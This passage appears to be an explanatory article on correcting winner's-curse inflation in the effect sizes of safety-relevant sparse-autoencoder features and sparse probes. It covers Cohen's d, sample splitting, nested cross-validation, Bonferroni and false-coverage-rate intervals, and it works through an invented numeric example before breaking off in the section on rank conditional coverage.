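# Correcting the winner's curse in effect sizes of safety-relevant features found by sparse probing

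## Sparse probing, effect sizes and why the top-ranked feature is overstated

Sparse probing identifies the few units inside a language model that carry information about a property of a text, such as whether it is deceptive or harmful. A researcher runs labelled texts through the model, records how active each unit becomes, and keeps the units that best separate texts with the property from texts without it. The degree of separation is an effect size, which serves as evidence that the model represents the property in those units. Researchers usually select the units and measure their effect sizes on the same texts, so the reported effect sizes tend to be too high. Statisticians call this upward bias the winner's curse and have several competing methods for correcting it.

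### Neurons, SAE features and sparse probes

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer turns every token into a long list of numbers, called activations, which the next layer takes as input. Some of these numbers are produced by neurons, units that each take a weighted sum of their inputs and apply a simple non-linear function to it. Neurons are the natural first place to look for a concept, but many of them are active for several unrelated reasons. In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) found many neurons that picked out a compound such as "social security" almost perfectly on a purpose-built dataset, but in wider text such neurons also fired on a huge variety of unrelated phrases.

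A sparse autoencoder (SAE) offers a different set of units. It is a second network, which researchers train on the activations of one layer, and it rewrites each list of activations x as a sum of a few fixed directions out of many thousands. In the version that Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, used, the strength of direction i is

f_i(x) = max(0, w_i · x + b_i)

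where training sets the weights w_i and the offset b_i. The SAE rebuilds x by adding up the directions in proportion to their strengths. Training minimises the squared error of the rebuilt x plus a penalty on the strengths, and the penalty keeps most of them at zero. Templeton and colleagues applied this to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, a 2024 model from the company Anthropic. Their SAEs had about 1, 4 and 34 million coordinates, of which on average fewer than 300 were active on any one token. Many papers call these coordinates latents. For the statistics it makes no difference whether a unit is a neuron or an SAE coordinate, and the word "feature" covers both.

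A probe is a simple classifier that predicts a label from activations. Gurnee and colleagues proposed sparse probes, which may use at most k features of a layer, so a successful probe also indicates where in the layer the information is. They trained these probes on the neurons of seven models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, for more than 100 concepts, ranging from the programming language of a file to a person's occupation (their paper calls these concepts "features").

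Trying every possible set of k neurons is out of the question when a layer has thousands of them. The usual shortcut scores each neuron on its own, and the simplest score is the difference in class means:

s_j = (mean activation of neuron j on texts with the concept) − (its mean activation on texts without it)

The researcher ranks the neurons by this score, keeps the top k, and refits a logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, on only those k. This crude rule works well. Gurnee and colleagues compared selection methods by F1, the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the probe's positive calls that are right) and recall (the share of actual positives that it catches). With a single neuron, ranking by mean difference gave an F1 of 0.832, compared with 0.831 for an algorithm that looks for the provably best subset and 0.573 for a random neuron. The ranking took 0.3 seconds, compared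 with 53 for the optimal search. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, applied the same method to SAEs. On 113 datasets, they ranked the coordinates by absolute difference in class means and, for their main comparisons, refitted on the top 16 or 128.

### How safety studies choose their features

Guo, Li and Chen (2026) report in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* that practitioners currently rank features by correlation with a behaviour, by difference in class means, or by a separate test for each feature. Safety papers use variants of these methods. *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?* (2025) selects the two SAE features in each layer whose activations differ most between truthful and deceptive inputs. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026), a study of refusal, keeps the 75 features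 out of 12,288 whose mean activations on harmful and harmless prompts differ by more than 0.1. *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) combines the direction of the mean difference with mutual information, a measure of how much a feature's activation reveals about the label, and keeps the top k features in each layer. *NeST* (2026) instead selects neurons whose weights in a linear probe are unusually large compared with those of other neurons in the same layer.

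Templeton and colleagues searched more informally. Their SAEs held too many features to inspect one by one, so they gave the model a prompt about the concept and looked at which features were most active. These were often features for punctuation or particular words. They then used sets of prompts, mostly a handful at a time, and kept the features that were active on all the positive examples and inactive on the negative ones. For a feature that responds to insecure code, they also fitted a linear classifier to a small dataset of secure and vulnerable programs. They also searched without contrasting examples, by inspecting the neighbours of a known feature and by estimating each feature's effect on the model's output. The search found features for deception, power-seeking, sycophancy, bias and dangerous content, and the researchers warned against inferring much from the fact that such features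 exist. They backed these features with example texts and steering experiments, so there is no inflated effect size to correct. The contrastive part of the search still meets the conditions for the winner's curse, because it selects from millions of candidates using very few texts.

Shi, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SAFER*, did attach a number to each feature. They studied reward models, networks that score a chatbot's answers and so guide its training. Reward models learn from pairs of answers to the same prompt, one chosen and one rejected. For each of the 16,384 features of an SAE, Shi and colleagues added up the activations over all the chosen answers (h⁺) and over all the rejected ones (h⁻), and computed

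s = (h⁺ − h⁻) / (h⁺ + h⁻ + C)

where C is the average of h⁺ + h⁻ across features. Without C, a feature that fired only twice, both times on chosen answers, would get the maximum score of 1. They ranked the features by the absolute value of s, had the language model GPT-4o rate the top of the list for relevance to safety on a scale of 1 to 5, and ended with 32 features that earned a 5. First among the 16,384 was feature 1472, with s = 0.59, which GPT-4o interpreted as capturing harmful, explicit or discriminatory content. The rating step weeds out features that separate the answers for reasons unrelated to safety. It leaves the size of s alone, and that size comes from the same data that put the feature first.

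### Cohen's d and AUC

A raw difference in activation is hard to interpret, because some features run on much larger scales than others. Cohen's d removes the scale by dividing by the spread within the classes:

d = (x̄₁ − x̄₀) / s_pooled

s_pooled = √{ [(n₁ − 1)s₁² + (n₀ − 1)s₀²] / (n₁ + n₀ − 2) }

Here x̄, s and n are the mean, the standard deviation and the number of texts in each class. A d of 0.8 means the two class averages are 0.8 standard deviations apart. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) used d as their main ranking score in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*. For every SAE feature, they took the highest activation in each text and computed d between reasoning and non-reasoning texts. They then kept the top 100 features.

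Another sample of prompts would give a somewhat different d. The standard error measures the typical size of that variation, and for d it is approximately

SE(d) ≈ √{ (n₁ + n₀)/(n₁n₀) + d²/[2(n₁ + n₀)] }

With 200 prompts per class, the standard error of the estimated effect size is 0.100 when d is zero and 0.104 when d is 0.8. Quadrupling the number of prompts halves it. Small samples also bias the estimate slightly upward, even without selection, but at 200 prompts per class this bias is about 0.2 per cent, small enough to ignore here.

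The main alternative to d is AUC, the area under the ROC curve. For a single feature, it is the probability that a random text with the concept has a higher activation than a random text without it. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. If activations in both classes follow normal distributions with the same spread, AUC equals Φ(d/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, so a d of 0.8 corresponds to an AUC of about 0.71. The conversion is rough for SAE features, since many are exactly zero on most texts. Switching to AUC does not avoid the winner's curse, because the luck that helps a feature rank first also inflates its AUC.

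### Two rounds of selection

The effect size in a paper's summary is usually the result of two selections. Within each probe, researchers keep the best few of a layer's thousands of features. They also fit a separate probe for every layer and every concept, sometimes for several SAEs as well, and then report the probes that did best.

It is easy to correct for the selection of neurons but forget the selection among held-out scores. Gurnee and colleagues computed F1 on held-out texts, which avoids bias from the choice of neurons. But when they summarised the results by model size, they reported the highest held-out score across each model's layers, which is a new selection on the held-out data. This probably has little effect on their broad comparisons, though the maximum is taken over 32 layers for the 6.9-billion-parameter model and only 6 for the 70-million-parameter one. Kantamneni and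 colleagues avoided this problem by using a separate validation score to choose among probes. They write that if they had built probes from a large set of SAEs and picked the best by its score on the test data, they could have been tricked into thinking that SAEs beat simpler methods.

Many papers guard against neither. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) gives the example of an SAE with 32,000 features, where a researcher might find hundreds that appear to track sentiment. It argues that most of these may be false without a correction for the number of comparisons.

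### Why the maximum is biased

Zrnic and Fithian (2024), in *A Flexible Defense Against the Winner's Curse*, set the problem out in general form. There are m candidates with true effects θ₁, …, θ_m and noisy estimates X₁, …, X_m. Each estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over repeated samples equals the true effect. The researcher reports the candidate with the largest estimate; call it w. Then, writing E for the average over repeated samples,

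E[X_w] = E[max X_i] ≥ max θ_i ≥ E[θ_w]

Berman, Zhang and Zhao (2026), in *Valuing Winners*, derive the first inequality from Jensen's inequality. The maximum is a convex function, so the average of the maximum is at least as large as the maximum of the averages. The second inequality holds because no winner's true effect can exceed the largest true effect. Therefore, the winner's estimate is on average at least as large as the winner's true effect, and strictly larger with ordinary continuous noise.

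The estimate for any one candidate averages out to the right value over all possible samples. But it is too high on average across the samples in which that candidate ranks first, because a candidate is more likely to rank first when chance has inflated its estimate.

Berman and colleagues distinguish two overstatements in the winner's estimated effect. The selective winner's curse is the gap between that estimate and the winner's own true effect, and the global winner's curse is the gap between the estimate and the best true effect in the pool. The selective curse minus the global curse is the regret, the amount lost by picking a candidate other than the best. A claim that a particular feature detects deception with a certain d is about that feature, so the selective curse is the one to correct.

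How large the bias is depends on how close the competition is. Take two candidates with independent, normally distributed errors, both with standard error σ, and let Δ be the gap between their true effects. The expected overstatement of whichever one wins is

√2 · σ · φ( Δ / (√2 · σ) )

where φ is the standard normal density, the familiar bell curve. With σ = 0.1, two candidates of equal merit give an overstatement of 0.056. A true gap of 0.1 brings it down to 0.044, a gap of 0.3 to 0.006, and a gap of 0.5 to about 0.0001. A candidate that is far ahead wins whatever its luck, so its victory says nothing about its luck. More rivals of equal merit push the other way: with 100 of them, the expected overstatement rises from 0.056 to 0.25.

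Geneticists have measured the winner's curse directly, because their studies test hundreds of thousands of variants at once and often retest the top ones on new people. Replications tend to give smaller effects than the original studies (Forde, Hemani and Ferguson, 2023, *Review and further developments in statistical corrections for Winner's Curse*). *The projack* (Zhou and Wright, 2015) lists ten variants from a psoriasis study that tested 480,000 variants on 2,750 people, alongside results from 10,000 new people. It gives each effect as an odds ratio, the factor by which a variant multiplies the odds of disease, so 1 means no effect. All ten ratios moved towards 1 in the new sample. The top variant had a test statistic of 15.3, far above the next at 6.2, and its ratio barely changed, from 2.79 to 2.64. Variants lower down lost much more of their apparent effect. One with a statistic of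 4.3 fell from 1.68 to 1.34, and another with 4.2 fell from 1.26 to 1.09.

*An empirical investigation into the impact of winner's curse on estimates* shows the same pattern for selection by a threshold. The researchers randomly split data from the UK Biobank, a large British health database, into thirds 100 times and estimated the effects of genetic variants on body mass index. In the splits where a variant passed the usual significance threshold, its estimated effect was up to five times its average over all splits. For variants whose smallest p-value was 10⁻¹³ or lower, the inflation stayed under 25 per cent. Estimates that only just clear a threshold are therefore suspect, as are those that only narrowly outrank a rival.

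### A worked example

In an invented example, a team looks for safety-relevant features in a model with 26 layers. It has one SAE per layer, each with 16,384 features, and tests ten concepts, including deception. That makes 26 × 16,384 × 10 = 4,259,840 candidates, each a combination of layer, feature and concept. For each concept, the team has 200 prompts with the property and 200 without, so the standard error of d is about 0.1. For simplicity, the example assumes that the standard error is 0.1 for every candidate and that the errors are normal and independent, although errors for real features of the same model are not independent.

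Suppose first that no feature separates anything, so that every true d is zero. Each estimate divided by its standard error is then a draw from the standard normal distribution, and the probability that all m of them fall below a value x is Φ(x) multiplied by itself m times. From this follows the average size of the largest draw:

| Search | Candidates | Expected largest draw, in standard errors | As Cohen's d |
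|---|---|---|---|
| One concept, one layer | 16,384 | 3.97 | 0.40 |
| One concept, 26 layers | 425,984 | 4.69 | 0.47 |
| Ten concepts, 26 layers | 4,259,840 | 5.14 | 0.51 |

A search of pure noise thus produces, on average, a "medium" top effect of about 0.51. Searching one layer for one concept already produces most of that, and a search 260 times larger adds only about 0.12. Adding prompts reduces the inflation far more than narrowing the search does. The refusal study *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* compared 5,500 harmful prompts with 5,500 harmless ones. At that sample size, the standard error of d is about 0.019, and the largest effect from noise alone in the full search over 4.26 million candidates would be near 0.10.

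In the example, the team's best candidate is a deception feature with d = 0.80, and the runner-up has d = 0.78. The top effect size is eight standard errors above zero. The chance that noise alone would put any of the 4.26 million candidates that far above zero is about three in a billion, so this feature does separate deceptive from honest prompts.

The top-ranked feature's exact effect size, and even its first place, are much less certain. Its estimate is 0.02 higher than the runner-up's, while the standard error of the difference between two independent estimates is 0.14. If two features had identical true effects, their estimates would differ by at least 0.02 about 89 per cent of the time.

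The expected overstatement is at most 0.51, because the winner's estimate is its true effect plus its own error, and that error cannot exceed the largest error in the pool. How far below 0.51 it falls depends on how many other features have true effects near the top, which the team cannot observe directly. If only the top two features were in contention, with equal true effects, the expected overstatement would be 0.056, and the estimate of 0.80 would imply a true d of around 0.74. With a hundred equal contenders, the same estimate would imply a true d of about 0.55.

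## Measuring the selected features again on fresh prompts

The simplest remedy for the winner's curse is to measure the selected feature again on prompts that were not used to choose it. Statisticians call this sample splitting when one dataset is divided into a discovery set and a confirmation set. A team can search the discovery set in any way it likes, then record the winning feature, its layer and the rule for combining activations across tokens. It then computes d for that one feature on the confirmation set and reports the estimate with an ordinary 95 per cent interval of plus or minus 1.96 standard errors.

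### Why the search no longer matters

Let w be the candidate that wins on the discovery set. If the two sets of prompts are independent, knowing everything about the discovery set reveals nothing about the errors in the confirmation set. So for any candidate j that might have won,

P(confirmation interval contains θ_w, given w = j) = P(ordinary interval for j contains θ_j) ≈ 0.95

The right-hand side is the coverage of an interval for a feature that the team named in advance. It does not depend on how many candidates the team searched. It also does not depend on correlations between features, because the interval uses only j's own estimate. By the same argument, the new estimate equals the winner's true effect on average, which removes the selective winner's curse. The guarantee is conditional on which feature wins, so it holds for each possible winner and not only on average over winners.

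Without a split, the ordinary confidence interval can miss the true value almost every time. Neufeld, Perry and Witten (2026), in *Inference conditional on selection*, simulated selecting a winner and computed the usual 90 per cent interval from the same data. The interval contained the winner's true value in 0.85 per cent of simulations when no candidate had a real effect, 78 per cent when the signal was medium, and 89 per cent when it was strong.

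A split also works when nobody could write the selection rule as a formula. Rinaldo, Wasserman and colleagues (2016) sought guarantees that hold for every selection procedure in *Bootstrapping and Sample Splitting For High-Dimensional, Assumption-Free Inference*, because real analysts plot their data, remove outliers and try several models before settling on one. Searches for safety features are at least as messy. Shi and colleagues, for example, had GPT-4o rate their top features for relevance to safety, and no formula describes how those ratings depend on the data. Rinaldo and colleagues also assume very little about how the data are distributed, which suits SAE features that are zero on most texts. For such a feature, the team can replace the textbook standard error with a bootstrap standard error, calculated by recomputing d on many random resamples of the confirmation prompts.

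If the team reports ten features, each interval has 95 per cent coverage on its own. For all ten intervals to contain their true effects with 95 per cent probability, the team can widen them from 1.96 to 2.81 standard errors. This correction only has to account for the ten features measured again, not the 4.26 million searched.

### What the split costs

The team in the worked example used all 200 prompts per class to choose the winning feature, so it cannot hold any out for confirmation now. If it had split them in half from the start, each half would have had 100 prompts per class and a standard error of about 0.14 instead of 0.10. If the winner's effect size were then estimated at d = 0.70 on the confirmation half, the interval would run from 0.42 to 0.98, or from a fairly small effect to a very large one.

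The damage to the search is easier to overlook. With a standard error of 0.14, the largest of 4.26 million pure-noise estimates averages 0.73, up from 0.51. A real feature has to beat that. The table assumes that one deception feature has a true d of 0.74 and that every other candidate is noise:

| Prompts per class: discovery / confirmation | Chance that the real feature ranks first | Half-width of the 95% interval |
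|---|---|---|
| 200 / none | 99% | no valid ordinary interval |
| 100 / 100 | 54% | 0.28 |
| 150 / 50 | 89% | 0.39 |
| 200 / 200 new | 99% | 0.20 |

An even split nearly halves the chance of finding the feature. *Evaluating methods for Lasso selective inference in biomedical research* (2020) cites simulations in which a 50–50 split was a good compromise, but those simulations concerned variable selection in regression. A search through millions of features needs more than half of the data for discovery, unless the effect is so large that the search would find the feature anyway.

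The last row of the table gives the best argument for fresh data in this field. A geneticist who wants a confirmation set must recruit thousands of people, whereas a team studying a language model can often generate another 400 prompts in a day and record only the selected features on them. Such a team can mostly avoid losing data to splitting by planning for the extra prompts. When labels are expensive, for instance because experts must judge whether an answer was deceptive, the team may have to split a limited sample, which leaves less data for each step. Methods that add random noise to the data before selection can then use the same sample more efficiently, according to *Splitting strategies for post-selection inference* (2021).

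Averaging the discovery and confirmation estimates to get a smaller standard error brings back half of the winner's curse. Trying several random splits and keeping the one with the largest estimate also inflates the effect size. *Valid Post-selection Inference in Assumption-lean Linear Regression* (2018) warns that splitting lets researchers pick the split they like. In the example, the estimate for a given feature varies between random halves of the same 200 prompts per class with a standard deviation of about 0.10, so keeping the largest estimate from ten splits would add about 0.15 to d.

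### Nested cross-validation, step by step

Cross-validation makes better use of scarce prompts by letting each one serve for selection in some rounds and for measurement in another. The nested version keeps the two roles apart within every round:

1. Divide the prompts into five outer folds, keep related prompts in the same fold, and set the first fold aside.
2. Divide the remaining prompts into three inner folds. For each setting under consideration, such as a layer or a number of features k, select the features and fit the probe on two inner folds and score it on the third. Rotate the inner folds and average the three scores.
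3. Take the setting with the best average. Using that setting, select the features and fit the probe again on everything outside the first outer fold.
4. Score the result once on the first outer fold.
5. Do the same with each of the other outer folds set aside, and average the five outer scores.

The researcher discards the winning inner score, which is inflated because it was picked for being the highest. The outer scores come from prompts that had no influence on the selection, provided the whole search happens inside the loop. If a researcher first ranks the features on all the prompts and then cross-validates a probe on the top 16, the prompts in the outer folds have already influenced the selection, and the winner's curse inflates the outer scores too.

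In the worked example, each round would search 160 prompts per class, which gives the real feature about a 93 per cent chance of ranking first, and all 200 would contribute to the measurement. The drawback is that five rounds can pick five different features. The average outer score is therefore the effect size to expect from whatever feature such a search returns. A single split or new prompts would better support a claim that one particular feature detects deception, because even if the same feature ranks first in all five rounds, every prompt has helped select it.

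Confidence intervals are also harder to get. *Cross-validation* (2021) shows that cross-validation estimates the average error over hypothetical datasets from the same source, rather than the error of the fitted model, and that the usual intervals around its scores miss the true error too often. The folds share most of their training data, so their scores are not independent. The paper's remedy is also called nested cross-validation, but it is meant to correct the width of the interval rather than to choose settings.

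### Choosing among ten settings or millions of features

The second round of selection, in which researchers pick a layer or a probe size by its held-out score, usually inflates the result much less than the search for features does. If m settings are equally good and any two of their errors have correlation ρ, the expected overstatement of the best one is

σ · √(1 − ρ) · c_m

where σ is the standard error of each score and c_m is the average largest value among m independent standard normal draws. For ten settings c_m is 1.54, compared with 5.14 for 4.26 million candidates. The correlation lowers it further. Probes of neighbouring sizes make nearly the same errors on the same test prompts, so luck favours them all together and does little to separate them. With σ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9, the best of ten settings is overstated by about 0.05, a tenth of what the full feature search produces from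 pure noise. The formula assumes that each setting's features came from other data. If every setting brings along its own winner from a search on the test prompts, the overstatement from that search comes on top.

Direct measurements are scarce. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) reduced activations to a few dimensions, then trained probes on them to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. For two models, they compared standard cross-validation with a nested version that searched ten possible numbers of dimensions. The standard AUC was higher by 0.005 for Qwen2-7B (0.910 against 0.905) and lower by 0.026 for GPT-2-Large (0.761 against 0.788, with the difference taken before rounding).

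Cho and colleagues conclude that choosing settings did not inflate their results. That is probably right, but their comparison is a poor measure of such inflation. The standard version used a fixed eight dimensions rather than the best-scoring of ten options, so it involved little selection. The negative difference may only mean that a tuned number of dimensions suited GPT-2-Large better than eight did. Both differences are also smaller than the spread between folds, which was around 0.04 to 0.05. The comparison also does not test how much choosing one feature from millions inflates its measured effect.

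### How recent studies use held-out prompts

Kantamneni and colleagues compared SAE probes with simpler methods using a held-out test they call a "quiver of arrows". They start with five ordinary kinds of probe, from logistic regression to small neural networks, each with ten possible settings. For each of the 113 datasets, they select the method with the highest validation AUC and record only its test AUC. They then add SAE probes to the options and repeat the selection. The change in test AUC is what a practitioner would gain from having SAEs available.

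With plentiful, balanced data, an SAE probe had the best validation score on 14 of the 113 datasets, yet adding SAE probes to the options slightly lowered average test AUC. With scarce data or unbalanced classes, SAE probes were selected more often but still brought no meaningful improvement. Adding an option can lower the test score, even though it can never lower the best validation score, because the new option sometimes wins by luck and displaces a better one. The researchers acknowledge that entering several SAE probes gives these more chances to win by overfitting. They also acknowledge a small leak, since they chose the SAE and the number of features k by test AUC. The leak does not undermine their negative conclusion, because it favoured the SAEs and the researchers followed trends across many datasets.

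Researchers can also use held-out prompts to measure something other than the quantity that selection distorted. Wang, Zou and Wu (2026), in *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?*, looked for a sycophancy feature in each of three Qwen3.5 models. For each model, they used 1,400 discovery prompts, each with a sycophantic and an independent answer, to select the feature, out of 32,768 or 65,536, with the largest average difference in activation between the two answers. They then used 350 held-out prompts to test steering, which means adding the feature's direction to the model's activations while it writes. In the smallest model, adding the direction turned 128 of 146 independent answers sycophantic, and subtracting it turned 109 of 190 sycophantic answers independent.

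That is good evidence that the direction influences behaviour, but it doesn't measure the strength of the association. Wang and colleagues report that the chosen feature is among the 50 largest differences in 47.7 to 78.0 per cent of pairs, depending on the model. They computed those figures on the discovery pairs, so the figures are inflated, though probably only modestly. With 1,400 pairs, the standard error of an average difference is under 3 per cent of the standard deviation of the differences, and the largest average difference among 32,768 noise features would be only about 0.11 standard deviations. Measuring the selected feature on the 350 held-out prompts, with both kinds of answer, would have shown how strong the association is without this inflation.

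The usual rule is to choose the layer with the best validation score. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) choose the layer, out of 32, with the highest cross-validated AUC on the training data, taking the earliest if several tie. They keep both members of each contrasting pair in the same fold. This method keeps the evaluation sets out of layer selection, but it does not always identify a clearly best layer. For deception, the cross-validated AUC was at least 0.996 at every layer from 11 to 20, and they chose layer 12 because it was the first to reach 1.000.

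The rule sometimes fails badly. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) applied it to existing lie-detection probes on Llama 3.3 70B, and for two of them it chose layers 4 and 5. On falsehoods that the model told while playing a persona, the layer-4 probe reached an AUC of 0.645 and the layer-5 probe 0.470. The researchers then chose layers using a separate role-play dataset, which moved the first probe to layer 22 and raised its AUC to 0.862, but moved the second to layer 36 and lowered its AUC to 0.196, a strong separation in the wrong direction. Chance is an unlikely explanation. The validation prompts came from the same source as the training prompts, so a shortcut that worked on one set also worked on the other, and splitting the data can't remove that kind of error.

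### What breaks a split

The guarantee holds only if the two sets are independent, and prompt datasets often don't meet this condition. *Sample Splitting and Weak Assumption Inference For Time Series* (2019) describes the problem as spillover from the selection half into the inference half. In the simple case where the two sets are equally large and a share r of the confirmation prompts are copies of discovery prompts, the winner keeps a fraction r of its discovery error. In the example with 100 prompts per class in each half, a pure-noise winner has an average d of 0.73 on the discovery set. With no overlap, this falls to zero on the confirmation set. If half of the confirmation prompts are copies, it falls only to 0.36, and the team wrongly confirms a feature that detects nothing.

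Duplicates in activation space are harder to spot than exact copies of a prompt. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, a 2026 study of synthetic dishonesty, traced suspiciously high held-out accuracy to short or templated responses whose averaged activations were identical or nearly identical. Some of these duplicates were in both the training and held-out sets. The study fixed this by grouping duplicates and keeping each group in one fold.

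Texts that share only a subject can also leak information across a split. *When the Wrong Key Wins* (2026) tested probes for hallucination on questions about scientists, first keeping all questions about a person on the same side of the split, then assigning questions at random. A small neural network reading Llama's activations scored 0.765 under the first split and 0.904 under the random one. Another kind of probe on the same model gained only 0.009 from the random split. The neural network could evidently learn facts about particular people, so the effect of a leak depends on what the method can memorise.

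Leakage can also lower scores. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (2026) used a dataset of nearly identical text pairs with opposite labels. A random split often put one text in the training set and the other in the test set, and the probe then gave the test text the label of its training counterpart. Accuracy at layer 8 was 0.244, far below chance, and rose to 0.56 when the pairs were kept together. A researcher who used the random-split scores to choose a layer would have been ranking layers by how well they memorise.

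The solution in each case is to split the prompts by the unit they share. *Sycophancy is an Educational Safety Risk* (2026), a benchmark for AI tutors, keeps each family of trick questions on one side of the split, because variants within a family have the same core. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) recommends assigning each unit by a hash, a fixed code computed from its name. Unlike a seeded random shuffle, this ensures that the unit stays on the same side when the dataset grows. The same study treats a near-perfect AUC as a warning sign.

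Reusing a clean confirmation set can bias its estimates. If the team sees a disappointing result, changes the token rule and measures again on the same prompts, those prompts have become part of the search. The same happens if it measures its top ten features again and headlines whichever does best. With ten equally good features, independent errors and a standard error of 0.14, this choice alone adds about 0.22 to d. The team can avoid this by reporting all ten, or by naming the feature it will headline before it measures any of them on the confirmation set.

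## Intervals that allow for every candidate searched

A team that has used all its prompts in the search and can't easily label more has to correct the winner's effect size with the data it already has. One approach keeps the estimate unchanged but widens its interval enough to be valid whichever feature had come first. The team then doesn't need to describe how it chose the winner, because the interval allows for every choice it could have made.

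### Bonferroni intervals

An ordinary 95 per cent interval misses the true effect with probability α = 0.05. The Bonferroni method allows each of m intervals to miss with probability only α/m:

X_j ± z · σ, where 2[1 − Φ(z)] = α/m

Here X_j is the estimate for candidate j and σ is its standard error. The chance that at least one of the m intervals misses its true effect is at most the sum of the separate chances, which is m × α/m = α. So the probability that all m intervals contain their true effects is at least 0.95, which is why statisticians call them simultaneous intervals.

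The winner's interval is one of the m. If all of them are right, it is right too, which gives the short proof that Weinstein and Yekutieli (2014), in *Selective Sign-Determining Multiple Confidence Intervals with FCR Control*, use:

P(winner's interval misses) ≤ P(at least one of the m intervals misses) ≤ α

As with fresh data, neither the selection rule nor the correlations between features matter, provided that the winner is one of the m candidates. *Confidence Intervals for Selected Parameters* (2019) states that intervals with 95 per cent simultaneous coverage also have at least 95 per cent coverage on average over the selected parameters, but the converse is false.

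In the worked example, where σ is 0.1 and the best deception feature has an estimated d of 0.80, the intervals are as follows:

| Candidates allowed for | Multiplier z | Half-width | Interval for d = 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, named in advance | 1.96 | 0.20 | 0.60 to 1.00 |
| 16,384 (one concept, one layer) | 4.67 | 0.47 | 0.33 to 1.27 |
| 425,984 (one concept, 26 layers) | 5.30 | 0.53 | 0.27 to 1.33 |
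| 4,259,840 (ten concepts, 26 layers) | 5.70 | 0.57 | 0.23 to 1.37 |

After the full search, the interval runs from 0.23 to 1.37, so the effect could be small or very large.

The multiplier grows slowly with the number of candidates, so overcounting them widens the intervals only a little. If the team also tried ten rules for combining activations across tokens, it would have 42.6 million candidates, and the half-width would rise from 0.57 to 0.61. If it tried those rules but left them out of the count, the guarantee would no longer hold, so a team that is unsure how many candidates it searched should round up.

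This interval is about twice as wide as the one from an even split, but the team can use all its prompts for the search, which makes it much more likely to find the real feature.

The normal approximation is a less obvious weakness. With 4.26 million candidates, each interval may miss only once in 85 million experiments. The normal distribution can fit the middle of an estimate's distribution well and still be badly wrong that far into the tails, especially for an SAE feature that is active on only a handful of prompts. A bootstrap doesn't help, because nobody can run enough resamples to estimate such a small probability. Searches also tend to return rare features. In *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026), a study of SAEs on small Pythia models, the twelve "most selective" features that the search first returned had top tokens that occurred only 3 to 29 times in held-out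 text. Discarding rarely active features before looking at the labels can reduce the problem.

### The upper end is wider than it needs to be

Morrison and Simon (2017), in *Rank conditional coverage and confidence intervals in high dimensional problems*, object that Bonferroni intervals stay centred on the estimate, even though the largest estimates are more often too large than too small. They add that most of the extra length above the estimate is therefore unnecessary.

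For the top-ranked candidate, a short argument shows how much of it can go. Let b be the candidate with the largest true effect. The winner w has an estimate at least as large as b's and a true effect no larger than b's, so

θ_w − X_w ≤ θ_b − X_b

The winner's true effect can therefore exceed its estimate by more than 1.96 standard errors only if b's does too. Because the choice of b doesn't depend on the data, this happens at most 2.5 per cent of the time, so the upper end needs no allowance for the search. Combining it with the Bonferroni lower end gives an interval of 0.23 to 1.00, still with at least 95 per cent coverage.

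This shortcut assumes equal standard errors and is valid only for the feature with the largest estimate. A feature that the team picked from the list for its interpretation needs the full interval. The lower end, which matters more for a claim that a feature detects deception, is 0.23 for both intervals.

### Reporting many features: the false coverage rate

Teams often report a list of features instead of one. Bonferroni intervals then guarantee, with 95 per cent probability, that no interval on the list misses. Benjamini and Yekutieli (2005), in *False Discovery Rate-Adjusted Multiple Confidence Intervals for Selected Parameters*, proposed a weaker target, the false coverage rate (FCR). If a team reports R intervals and V of them miss, then

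FCR = E[ V / max(R, 1) ]

so an experiment in which the team reports nothing counts as having no misses. The procedure has three steps:

1. Apply the selection rule and count the selected features, R.
2. For each selected feature, find the smallest number of features that the rule could have selected had that feature's estimate been different but still good enough for selection. For common rules, including "take the top 20", this number is simply R.
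3. Report an ordinary interval for each selected feature at level 1 − αR/m instead of 1 − α/m.

The proof is simple when R is fixed in advance. Each of the m possible intervals misses with probability αR/m, so the expected number of misses in the whole pool is αR. Even if all of those misses fell on reported features, the expected share of misses among the R reported intervals would be α. The proof is harder when R depends on the data, and Benjamini and Yekutieli's result assumes that the estimates are independent.

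If the team reports its top 20 features, each interval has level 1 − 0.05 × 20/4,259,840. The multiplier is 5.17 and the half-width 0.52, so the interval for the deception feature runs from 0.28 to 1.32. Reporting 1,000 features would reduce the half-width to 0.44. If the team reports only its best feature, R = 1 and the interval is no narrower than Bonferroni's, because the two are the same.

FCR intervals work well with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a common way to limit the expected share of false positives among selected features. The procedure sorts the p-values, finds the largest R for which the R-th smallest is at most αR/m, and selects the R features with the smallest p-values. Weinstein and Yekutieli show that, with ordinary symmetric intervals, this is exactly the largest set of features whose FCR intervals all exclude zero. A team that already uses the procedure can compute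 the intervals from numbers it has.

The FCR does not measure how often an interval contains the true effect once a feature has been selected. Morrison and Simon explain why no interval could guarantee such coverage under some common selection rules. Suppose every true effect is zero and a researcher reports a feature only if its interval excludes zero. Then every reported interval is wrong, however wide the intervals are. The FCR is still low if the intervals are wide enough, because the researcher then reports nothing in most experiments.

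### Which of the twenty intervals miss?

An FCR of 5 per cent means that, on average, one of 20 reported intervals misses. The misses need not fall evenly on the list, and readers care most about the top. Morrison and Simon therefore define rank conditional coverage, the probability that the interval for the estimate ranked i contains its true effect:

RCC_i = P( θ_s(i) lies in the interval for s(i) )

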